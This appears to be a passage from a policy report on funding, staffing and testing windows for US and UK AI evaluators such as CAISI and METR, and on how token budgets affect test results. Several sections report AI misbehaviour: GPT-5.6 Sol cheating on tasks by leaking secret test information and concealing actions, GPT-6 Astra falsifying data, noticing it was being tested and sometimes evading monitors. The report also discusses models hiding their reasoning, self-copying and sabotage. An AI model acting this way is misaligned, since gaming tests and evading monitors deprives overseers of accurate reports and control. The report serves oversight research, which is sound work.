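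Congress has not agreed to it. In May the House Appropriations Committee voted 32–28 for a bill that would cut a group of science agencies, including NIST, by 31% overall, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). That overall cut doesn't determine how much CAISI would get, and Mondaq expected negotiations to narrow the differences between agencies. In late November, with a government shutdown deadline approaching, Congress still had not agreed on total spending for the year, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

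The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, authorise $20 million a year and order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

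Obernolte thinks CAISI needs far more money, and said at the July hearing that the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" but didn't endorse that figure. Obernolte had already proposed raising the bill's funding to $100 million in committee, but withdrew the amendment on the grounds that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to House rules, which it says capped the bill's funding at $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

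The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would also authorise $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and CAISI would license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

The draft, from June 2026, would also have overridden many state AI laws. Most Democrats objected, which left it little chance of passing in this Congress, and its sponsors began trying to pass parts of it separately. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been revising the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and would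 override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the bill's prospects, but Trump could still veto it.

IFP has made the most detailed estimate of what CAISI could do with more money. On $26 million a year, CAISI could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or hacking. To carry out all of the administration's AI plan, it would need up to $84 million. The largest part, $24.6 million, would pay for developing tests and standards, and another $13.7 million would pay for running tests and following developments in AI. IFP sets compute at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million. The estimate draws on interviews with people at evaluation organisations, but its staffing levels depend on a judgement about how much work is enough.

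The administration could provide some of this money without waiting for Congress. IFP says NIST has discretion over roughly 70% of the $1.1 billion that funds its core scientific work. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that discretionary money. CAISI's small size is partly the administration's choice, though expanding it would leave less for other NIST programmes, especially if Congress cuts the agency's budget.

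### Limits that money would not remove

A larger budget would let CAISI hire more people, run more tests and pay its senior researchers closer to the market rate. It might also reduce ordinary turnover, but Burns's departure had nothing to do with pay. Anyone considering the director's job now has to allow for the White House removing them within days, perhaps because of a former employer. Many of the best candidates have worked at frontier developers, so a rule against people from a particular company would shrink an already small field. A law giving CAISI permanent status might make the centre harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself protect its director.

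The ban on publishing is likely to make hiring harder too, because researchers often want credit for their work and want others to test it. It also makes CAISI's performance hard to judge. Transformer notes that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings only within the government. More money would produce more findings, but they would stay unpublished unless the White House lifted the ban, which it could do immediately and at no cost.

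CAISI also has no power to make developers provide access or follow its advice. Other government officials do have some power over releases, and they used it to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable. The $20 million bill would not change this. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI authority over auditors, but not over a developer's decision to release a model.

The American AI Security Act would go further but give the main role to the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the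 government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the review would be binding only if the NSA had enough staff and money to finish on time.

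## Nonprofit evaluators: money, staff and pay

METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, has recently raised money much faster than it has hired people. In the six months to August 2026, donors promised it about $71 million, seven times what Congress gave CAISI for the whole fiscal year. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says the problem is a shortage of qualified people, not money. She is probably right about METR at its present size, but a much larger METR would also need a lot more money.

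### METR's growth

Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, began the work in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its first large grant was about $17 million, its share of about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

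METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC in October 2026. That is less than the grant it announced the same year, so some of the grant must have counted towards other years. The $71 million is also money committed to METR, not money it has already received. Spread over three years, it would come to about $24 million a year, compared with $10 million to $15 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 and about $89 million a year for the UK institute.

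The new money will pay for studies of what AI can do on its own and of AI systems that improve their successors, according to METR's *Updates*. It will also fund risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems.

METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), and about 35 by the start of August. METR's website lists 27 technical staff and six operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff. Anthropic probably has about 3,000 technical employees, more than 100 times as many as METR.

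METR's technical staff have a lot to cover. Between 20 October and 5 November they published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the results of a three-week test that METR and Redwood Research ran on OpenAI's monitoring system. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that six METR staff will also get employee-level access to a developer's systems.

METR also has to protect several developers' secrets, so its staff of a few dozen now has to maintain security good enough for companies with thousands of employees. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case.

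### Pay

METR pays far more than government evaluators do. The table gives salaries from its job advertisements.

| Year | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| 2026 | Research | $250,000–$450,000 |
| 2026 | Cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–$428,581 |
| 2026 | Evaluation execution | $286,000–$503,000 |

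METR's minimum advertised salary for researchers has risen by more than half since it advertised for research scientists in 2024, although the posts may not be equivalent. METR says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that very experienced and exceptional researchers could earn much more than the advertised maximum. The infrastructure post requires at least eight years of experience with cloud systems. The best-paid post, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, is for an engineer who runs models on tasks, checks the results and improves the software used for this work.

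The lowest salary METR advertised in 2026 is well above the maximum pay at the UK institute's highest technical level and on the ordinary federal pay scale, which is roughly $195,000 in both cases.

METR describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as "competitive with top AI labs". Anthropic's accounts suggest this is fair. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's personnel costs, excluding stock, came to an annual rate of about $360,000 for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September. The true average was higher because the company had fewer employees during those six months, but it also includes benefits and non-technical staff.

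The pay gap comes mainly from shares. On the same basis, Anthropic's stock compensation added about $830,000 per employee per year, and METR has no shares to offer. One of METR's older listings described pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "excluding equity". METR can match a developer's salary, but someone who moves there from Anthropic may have to give up most of their total pay.

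### Funding rules and free tokens

METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted money from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule could cost METR a lot of money, since Anthropic's employees are due to earn shares worth billions of dollars and some of them would probably like to support AI safety work.

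METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people at the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also funded it. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models.

METR doesn't charge developers for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. For example, CNBC reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor investigated the attack without payment from OpenAI. But developers give METR access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

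If a developer stopped providing free tokens for a released model, METR could continue its work by buying them like any other customer, though its costs would rise. An unreleased model isn't for sale, and METR can't run it on rented computers because the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. A larger budget would not raise that limit.

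Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". METR's funding rules protect its income after a critical report, but it could still lose access to the next model.

METR has some bargaining power because investors and developers follow its measurements of AI progress closely, and a company that stopped working with it might have to explain why. Less famous evaluators may have to act together. If most evaluators insisted on the same conditions, a developer would find it harder to replace a demanding one with one that asked for less. METR contributed to AEF-1, the voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation. Conrad Stosz, the head of governance at the nonprofit Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, according to NPR.

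### Other evaluators and their conflicts of interest

Most other evaluators specialise too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what several of them tested before developers released new models. SecureBio ran automated biology tests and had people probe the models by hand. Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behaviour. METR tested whether models could automate AI research, copy themselves to other computers or carry out sabotage. A virologist at SecureBio can't easily take over Apollo's work on deception, so the total number of evaluators overstates how many could work on any one problem.

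Some evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which measures how well models do tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Unlike METR's donors, its investors will want a return. A commercial evaluator that sells to the developers whose models it rates could lose a customer by giving a bad rating. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position has to ask whether its business is "going to dry up."

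Andrew Freedman of Fathom thinks evaluators that depend on developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" the developers' work. He wants the government to license evaluators. Freedman has a stake in the argument because Fathom helped draft the part of the FRONTIER Act that deals with this, but these evaluators do have an incentive to approve their clients' work.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate its models. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one contract, though it may hope to sell Anthropic other services. Pooled funding would prevent any single developer from cutting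 off an evaluator's income, but the developers might still influence the pool together.

Philanthropic money raises a different concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. Donors and staff who already hold that view may accept alarming results more readily than reassuring ones.

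METR's record is some evidence against a simple bias of this kind. Its best-known chart suggests that AI is improving very quickly. But METR also ran a randomised trial in which software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower, The Star reports. An organisation that wanted only to alarm people would have had little reason to publish that result. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster.

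### Where the expertise comes from

Evaluators need people who can write and run tests, and people with experience of how frontier developers work. Barnes and several leaders of the UK institute have that experience. METR's recent recruits come from a wider range of backgrounds. Its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions researchers from top PhD programmes, contractors who became full-time employees, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. A new PhD can be an excellent researcher but is unlikely to have seen how a developer trains its best model or decides what its internal agents may do.

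The best-known moves have been from developers to evaluators, such as those of Barnes, Jade Leung at the UK institute, and Paul Christiano and Collin Burns at CAISI. These cases can't show which direction is more common, because organisations are more likely to announce impressive recruits than departures. The value of developers' shares is a strong reason to move from an evaluator to a developer.

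Staff who come from a developer can also have a conflict of interest, for instance if they still own its shares. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

Some facts about a model are very hard for even a good evaluator to discover from outside. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without human knowledge or permission. As part of this, it examined whether the companies could catch a misbehaving model by monitoring its reasoning. METR concluded that this was likely to work, partly because of what the companies told it about how their models are built. The companies also said they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

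A company could train a model to write reasoning that looks clear but hides what the model is doing, and an outsider who saw only the finished text might not notice. METR could ask the companies about their training but had to take their word for part of the answer. Someone who had worked on training at one of these companies would have a better idea of what else might cause the same problem and which records to ask for.

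Evaluators can fill some of the gaps by talking to developers' staff, but this may put the staff at risk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, which would leave evaluators more dependent on what the company chooses to tell them.

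### Is money the main limit?

Barnes told Business Insider in the summer that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising substantial funds, according to Business Standard. She would ideally like the team to be many times larger, according to 金融界's Chinese summary of the interview, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

METR's growth fits her account. Its staff grew by at most two-thirds between April and October, while the commitments it raised in six months were more than five times its contributions for all of 2024. But hiring takes longer than fundraising, and METR is selective. Candidates usually complete some combination of work tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR also wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, which excludes good people who don't want to move there.

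Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, sees the same shortage. He told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and those about how AI companies govern themselves. Several American bills would require outside audits, and the auditors would have to recruit from the same small group.

By a rough calculation, money would become a problem again if METR could find 100 more people to hire. At the midpoint of the salary range for the evaluation post, 50 people would earn about $20 million a year in total, so $71 million would cover their salaries for three and a half years. With 100 more people at the same pay, salaries would total about $60 million a year, and the money would last about 14 months even if METR spent nothing on offices, security or compute. That annual salary bill is less than half METR's recent pace of fundraising but more than four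 times the contributions it received in 2024.

The staff shortage also depends on what evaluators can pay. Anthropic spent the equivalent of about $1.2 million a year per employee in the first half of 2026, including stock. If METR paid 50 people that much, its $71 million would last only about 14 months. Higher pay might attract experienced people from developers, including their safety teams, and from other evaluators, but it wouldn't quickly increase the number of people who know how to do the work.

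Vals AI almost quadrupled its staff in 2026, which suggests that an evaluator with investors can find capable people quickly. But its work differs from that of the nonprofits, and someone who can measure how well a model does an industry's tasks may know little about how an AI system could escape human control.

Smaller evaluators can still run short of money. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them could cost $1 million before anyone ran a model on it.

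METR acknowledges in its advertisement for the evaluation post that its evaluations lack the "scale, reliability, and speed" they would need for a formal role in regulation. The new engineer is supposed to build software that makes evaluations faster. This would let the same staff test more models, but it wouldn't give them more days with a model before its release.

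## How long evaluators get before a release

Outside evaluators had at most eight days to test each of the 2026 models in the table below before the public could use it. The developer decides when to give evaluators access and when to release the model.

Developers often don't disclose how long outside tests took. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the figures that developers and evaluators have published, then checked some of them. Most of the table's entries up to GPT-5.5 come from that list. METR's report confirms the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from NPR and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last column gives the testing time reported by the developer or evaluator, and a dash marks a missing date.

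| Model | Evaluator | First access | Testing ended or first findings due | Release | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August 2024 | 9 September | 12 September 2024 | 12 days |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 9 September | 12 September 2024 | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | – | February 2025 | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | – | – | February 2025 | 7 days |
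| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | – | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 1 August | 7 August 2025 | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | – | 29 September 2025 | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 14 November | 19 November 2025 | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | about 20 November | 24 November 2025 | 8 days |
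| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | – | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | – | 5 February 2026 | one week |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 9 April | 23 April 2026 | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | – | – | 3 September 2026 | 4 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | – | – | 3 September 2026 | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | – | – | by 10 September 2026 | none before release |

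### The trend since 2024

Evaluators got more time up to the summer of 2025 and have had less since. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, then three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. No evaluator in the table had ten days or more with a 2026 model.

Two evaluators got less time before release with a developer's later models than with its earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5 and four with GPT-6 Astra.

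Windows in 2026 were probably shorter than in mid-2025 and about as short as in 2024, but the evidence is thin. METR, which had the longest windows in 2025, gives no dates of access in its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5.1 may also be an exception. Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, writes that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. But The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that this may have been a single decision, not a policy, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute's access has since returned.

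These testing periods were also far shorter than the guidance recommends. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods, miclchen notes. METR came closest, with 17 weekdays between first getting access to GPT-5 and reaching preliminary results. A minor update may need less time, but Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception, and Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its highest category for hacking ability.

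### Why developers keep the windows short

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the demands that longer tests place on developers. Employees have to supervise the evaluators and set up secure access, and a long test can interfere with the release schedule. Few employees may have done this work before, and those who have may be busy. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

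Developers also worry about security. An evaluator might leak details of a model's weaknesses, or misuse a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Some kinds of access also reveal trade secrets. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works with several companies might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

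Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and a single employee who coordinates the test. Standard terms would save time on negotiation. The security argument is a better reason to limit what evaluators can see than to limit their time, since an evaluator who intends to leak a secret can do so after three days.

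The schedule is harder to change because developers keep altering a model until shortly before its release. A longer test therefore has to start with a less finished version. Outside experts began testing GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, but they used snapshots from different stages of its training. An evaluator could use an early version to prepare and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. This would take more of the developer's staff time but wouldn't have to delay the release.

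Testing sometimes ends well before a release. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the model on 23 April, the date of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI needed some of that time to consider the results before deciding whether to release the model, but a few more days would have added substantially to the eight days SecureBio had.

### What evaluators can't do in a few days

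A short window mostly limits evaluators to tests they already have. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, before the release on 5 February. It had less time to test than those dates suggest. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. Apollo could have run its existing tests and published the scores, but those scores might have been misleading.

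Evaluators also have little time to investigate strange results. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments, and on two of those days it had fast access to a version with visible reasoning. In one simulation, Astra was supposed to help with research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's reasoning showed that it often suspected it was being tested. It mentioned this in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at another. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour, which looks like a great improvement, was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. To learn more, Apollo would probably have had to build more realistic simulations and check whether Astra behaved differently in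 them.

The UK institute had a similar problem with the simulated hacking exercises in which Astra attacked outside targets. Astra often considered whether an exercise was real, and the institute couldn't yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour. The institute was still running further experiments when OpenAI published its system card.

The institute also ran out of time to finish testing how well people could monitor Astra. In its quicker tests, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, without writing out any reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. A model that can do more without written reasoning gives a monitor less to read, so the next step was to test whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent, but the institute did not complete those tests.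 OpenAI's own tests found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, but the institute had no results to compare with them.

Last-minute changes to a model also use up time. METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI said the second checkpoint was final, but the next day it warned METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the public version to 19 November.

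METR collected its main results after the warning, so an evaluator with automated tests can rerun those tests quickly. It had less time for slower work. METR had looked for broken tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier checkpoint, and it examined the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts from two checkpoints. It also relied on written assurances from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said it assumed these assurances were true and had not verified them.

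### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that an evaluator can have good access to a model and still fail to measure it. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, so METR did not have to guess whether the released model would behave differently. It also provided a version without the usual refusals, the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex, the software that runs OpenAI's models as coding agents. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire METR used earlier in the year to assess risks inside the company.

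METR tried to measure the model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A very capable model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its estimate depends heavily on a few long ones. The curve also uses the logarithm of task length, so a small shift in the curve can multiply the estimate.

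GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

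METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each method has a serious weakness. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives full credit for tasks that might have been too hard for it. The second row leaves out the cheating attempts, but this left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Its confidence interval therefore runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

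Cheating had been a minor problem seven months earlier, when METR found it in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the model's estimated time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating runs, and the highest figure was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR concluded that none of its three estimates robustly measured the model's capabilities.

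METR also thinks the prompts in its software and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. With more time, it might have closed the loopholes, changed the instructions and run the tasks again, but it would still have had very few long tasks.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the highest level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems at software and research.

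The conclusion is plausible, since fully automating AI research is a very demanding threshold. But the evidence for it was much less independent than METR's access to the model might suggest, because OpenAI provided the scores. The trend is a reasonable guide to what the next model will probably be like, but one purpose of testing is to find out whether a model has broken the trend.

METR had seen the model cheat, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model concealed what it had done. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This is only moderate evidence, because OpenAI could report only the incidents it had caught, and a model that was better at hiding its behaviour would have been caught less often. METR recognised that if future models seem to misbehave less often,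 it may be because they have learned to avoid detection.

The terms of the evaluation also limited what METR could publish. It had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. The two organizations had an informal understanding that the review was to check for confidential information, not to vet conclusions about safety. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it was free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on public information.

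METR explained in a footnote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still supported the arrangement because both sides could try out methods of outside testing without the friction of a formal relationship.

The same warning had appeared in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November. OpenAI had also told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. There is no sign that OpenAI used this power to suppress METR's conclusions. But the public would find it difficult to know if a developer had done so, since the same agreement could prevent the evaluator from explaining what was missing.

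### Risk before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a developer can put the public at risk just by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. It therefore rejects the comparison with cars, which makers crash-test before selling because a car in the factory poses little danger to the public. A test just before release makes most sense if the danger comes from customers.

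A test at release can't prevent harm that a model causes earlier, and METR describes several ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model's weights and use them without any of the developer's safeguards. Employees could misuse the model, perhaps for ideological reasons, while the public didn't know it existed. The model could also pursue goals its developer never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company, and this might happen even during training.

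METR also points out that developers can't remove all of these risks by withdrawing a model. A company can stop customers and its own staff from using the model, but someone could still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. If an evaluator had started a 20-business-day test four weeks before the announcement, the model would already have been in internal use for at least two weeks. Longer testing windows would make the results more reliable, but testing might still start after internal use begins.

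METR wants developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to test for dangerous capabilities before many employees start using a model. It also recommends stronger security, better monitoring of internal use, and more openness about how developers make decisions. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

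By June 2026, METR considered regular assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for judging the risk of misalignment than tests of a single model at its public release. It had tried this with four developers from 16 February to 16 March, in an assessment not tied to any release (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). An evaluator can prepare for such a review months in advance, and a delay doesn't hold up a product, so the developer has less reason to rush the evaluator.

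The terms were also better. The companies could remove their own non-public information from the public report but had no right to approve it. A few months later, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that again gave OpenAI a right of approval.

Regular reviews would still leave gaps, because a reviewer who comes twice a year could miss the whole period in which a company tests a model internally and then replaces it. METR tentatively planned its next review for late 2026, and OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra between March and September. More frequent reviews would help, as would an extra review whenever a company starts using a much more capable model internally.

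Public release also creates risks, because millions of people can then try to misuse the model. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many of these harms and doesn't want developers to stop doing it. SecureBio would still need to check before release whether a new model helps people make biological weapons and whether its safeguards work.

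## How much compute and task-building a valid test needs

Giving a model more compute on a test can show whether it failed because it couldn't do the task or because the evaluator stopped it too soon, and the larger evaluators can usually afford the extra compute. Long, realistic tasks are harder to get, since building one can take months and someone has to find out how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

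### The UK institute's briefing of July 2026

In early July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what AI models can do, particularly in hacking. It added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use on a task, and count the task as a failure if the model reaches the limit before finishing. For *More compute, more capability*, AISI set much higher limits than usual and recorded how many tokens each successful run used. The score at any lower limit is the share of runs that succeeded within it, so one set of runs gives a curve of score against token limit.

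*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). It also included the institute's earlier results from two hacking tests, bringing the total to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had ten runs at every benchmark task and could submit answers repeatedly. In five of those runs, it was told whether each answer was right. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part.

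| Test | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain above the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
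| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | all ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | three of five models still improving |

The hacking results support the warning best. Models solved about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14.

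In software engineering, the benefit of a larger token budget depends on the size of the original budget. AISI reports that scores rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But some published tests already allow 7.3 million or 16 million tokens, and raising those limits added little. The gain on FrontierMath was larger, but it was measured on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

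The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is partly due to the scoring, which counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was right. Models that were told whether their answers were right gained 15.5 points, and those that were not gained 8.3. Someone who asks a hard question usually has no answer key to provide that feedback, but a hacker can normally see whether an attack has worked.

### Why more tokens help, and when to stop

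An AI agent working on a long task writes a command, reads the result, corrects its mistakes and tries again. Every step uses tokens, so longer tasks need more of them. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person needs. The number of tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.

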